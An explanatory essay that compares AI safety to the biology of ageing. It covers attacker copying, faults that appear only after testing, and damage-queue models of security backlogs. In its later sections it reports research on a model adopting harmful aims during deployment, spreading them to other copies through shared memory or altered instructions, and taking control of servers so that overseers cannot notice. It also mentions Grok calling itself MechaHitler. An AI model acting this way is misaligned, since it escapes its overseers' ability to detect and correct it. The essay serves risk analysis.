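Ageing happens separately in each body, so health statistics can rely on averages. If 99 people out of 100 postpone an illness by five years and the last person doesn't, the average delay is still almost five years. Attackers, however, gain an AI capability as soon as one source they can use has it. If 99 developers postpone a capability by five years and the last one publishes it as an open-weight model, the public gets it with no delay.

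Copying helps defenders too. A doctor has to treat each patient's heart disease separately, while a programmer can write one patch for millions of computers. If those computers installed it automatically, the patch could spread almost as fast as an attack. In practice, organisations take weeks to install patches, so attackers usually benefit from copying sooner.

Unlike a diseased artery, attackers look for ways around a defence, and they can learn from the defence itself, as when GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's security fixes into attacks. The nearest medical parallel is infectious disease, where bacteria evolve resistance to drugs. Random mutation and selection can make some treatments useless over time, even without anyone studying the drug.

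The comparison also fails because AI companies are in a commercial race. A man who runs every morning doesn't make his neighbour fall ill sooner, but if a leading AI company slows down, a rival may take over its customers and use the revenue to move faster. Or the rival may slow down too, because it has fewer new ideas to copy. Studying one company's restraint the way Fries studied runners could therefore be badly misleading about what would happen to everyone else.

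### Harm that appears after the test

Research on ageing may also help explain why developers miss some faults. In a lecture published in 1952, the biologist Peter Medawar explained why evolution has left animals with so many diseases of old age. In the wild, most animals die of accidents, hunger or predators long before they grow old. A gene that kills its carriers late in life therefore has little effect on how many offspring they leave, so natural selection barely acts against it.

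Suppose 10 percent of animals die in accidents every year, whatever their age, and the survivors breed at a constant rate from birth. A gene that kills at the age of one removes 90 percent of an animal's expected offspring. A gene that kills at 20 removes only 12 percent, because few animals live that long and those that do have already had most of their young. Selection against the later-acting gene is therefore more than seven times weaker.

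Similarly, developers who test a model thoroughly before release and hardly at all afterwards will correct faults that appear early and miss those that appear late. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how a model could have mostly harmless aims during testing and then adopt dangerous ones during use, perhaps when somebody gives it an unusually ambitious task with real resources. Such cases may be too rare to show up in tests. If a model went wrong in one session out of 10,000, testers who ran 2,000 sessions would have an 82 percent chance of missing the problem. In a million sessions of ordinary use, the problem would occur about 100 times.

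Medawar's argument fits companies less well in other ways. Natural selection can't look ahead, but a company can run longer tests, simulate real use and watch the model after its release. It can also use what it learns to change the model, whereas an animal that falls ill in old age has already passed on its genes. Anthropic, for instance, saw the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview during internal use, early enough to act before any wider release. The comparison is closer for open-weight models, because the developer can't correct copies that other people already have.

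Selection also favours genes that help animals breed, whatever happens to the animals later. A company, however, has reasons to care about what happens after release, including lawsuits and lost customers. Commercial pressure may weaken these reasons, but they don't vanish with time as selection does.

### Damage, repair and drifting aims

Many biologists think that the death rate rises with age because damage builds up faster than the body can repair it. Ledberg (2020), in *Exponential increase in mortality with age is a generic property*, models this as a queue. New damage arrives at a constant rate λ, and the body repairs it at a rate μ that falls slowly with age. The chance that at least θ pieces of damage are waiting for repair is

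P = (λ/μ)^θ

and the risk of death is proportional to this chance. In one of Ledberg's examples, 500 pieces of damage arrive each day, and the danger begins when 80 are waiting. The body can repair 550 a day at birth and about 511 a day at the age of 80. Repair capacity has fallen by only 7 percent and still exceeds the damage, but the chance of a dangerous backlog has risen from 0.05 percent to about 17 percent. The risk grows almost exponentially, as Gompertz's law describes, although nothing in the body has suddenly gone wrong.

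Security teams that are only just keeping up could face the same problem. They might clear nearly every report on an ordinary day, but a small rise in reports or a few resignations could leave them with long backlogs. Glasswing is already past that point, since reports have been arriving several times as fast as patches. In Ledberg's model, damage then grows without limit. But the comparison exaggerates the problem for software, because most of these reports describe old flaws that the search has only now found, and a program doesn't have an endless supply of them. Maintainers can also recruit help or use AI to write patches, while an ageing body can't add repair capacity in these ways.

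A model that runs for months, keeps notes and receives further training could move away from the state in which testers examined it, a process often called alignment drift. This may resemble the wear that comes from accumulating damage, but Redwood Research worries mainly that one copy of a model will pick up a harmful aim and pass it to others through shared code, memory files, the internet or the servers that run the model. It gives the example of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which for a time often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X.

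In Ledberg's model of ageing, each piece of damage arrives by chance, and one piece doesn't produce another. A harmful aim could instead spread like an infection, because AI copies that hold it act to pass it on, for instance by changing the instructions that other copies receive. The number of affected copies might then grow quickly from a single case, and the average condition of the copies beforehand would give little warning.

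Drift is also easier to reverse than ageing. A company can delete a model's notes, restore its original parameters and start again, which no doctor can do for a patient. But the restored model still has the weakness that let the problem start, so the same kind of task might set it off again. The company also has to notice the problem first, and a model that had gained control of the servers might prevent that.

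Redwood Research thinks this kind of spread is quite unlikely in current models, because they are still unreliable and poor at long-term planning and concealment. It expects the risk to increase as models improve and companies let them remember more. Among the safety documents it reviewed from five developers, only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos discussed the danger explicitly.

It also warns against assuming that the next model is safe because earlier ones never spread harmful aims. Under Gompertz's law, a 40-year-old man will probably survive each of the next 40 years, but his yearly chance of dying will grow about thirtyfold over that time. His survival so far is therefore good evidence about next year but poor evidence about the distant future. If AI models change much faster than people age, a record of safe use goes out of date much sooner.
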